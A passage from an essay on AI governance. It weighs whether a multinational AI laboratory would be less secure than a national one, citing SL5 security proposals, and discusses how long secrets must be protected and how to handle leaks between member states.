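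Defenders of a multinational laboratory can reply that a national one would not be secure either. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the American think tank IFP, proposes a national programme of work on hardware, software, staff and buildings to reach that level, which suggests that American companies have not reached it yet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the level, appeared only in May 2026. American companies also employ many foreign researchers, so they face some of the same pressure from foreign governments.

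This reply shows that the sceptic should not compare a multinational laboratory with a perfectly secure national one. But a laboratory where nine governments have a right to place staff is still a greater security risk than one run by a single government that tries to keep foreign spies out.

The laboratory may not need to keep every secret for long. Some techniques are valuable for only a few weeks before rivals discover them or something better replaces them, so a compartment with a 90% chance of protecting such a technique for a year would be good enough. A technique that made biological weapons easier to build would need stronger protection, because it would stay dangerous for much longer.

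The strength of the objection also depends on whom the members want to keep the secret from. If they mainly want to keep their work from outsiders, they can share most of it among themselves and concentrate on protecting the weights. If they would regard a leak to a fellow member as a disaster, the sceptic is probably right. The laboratory could make such a leak less likely, but it would still have to employ people from the state that must not find out.
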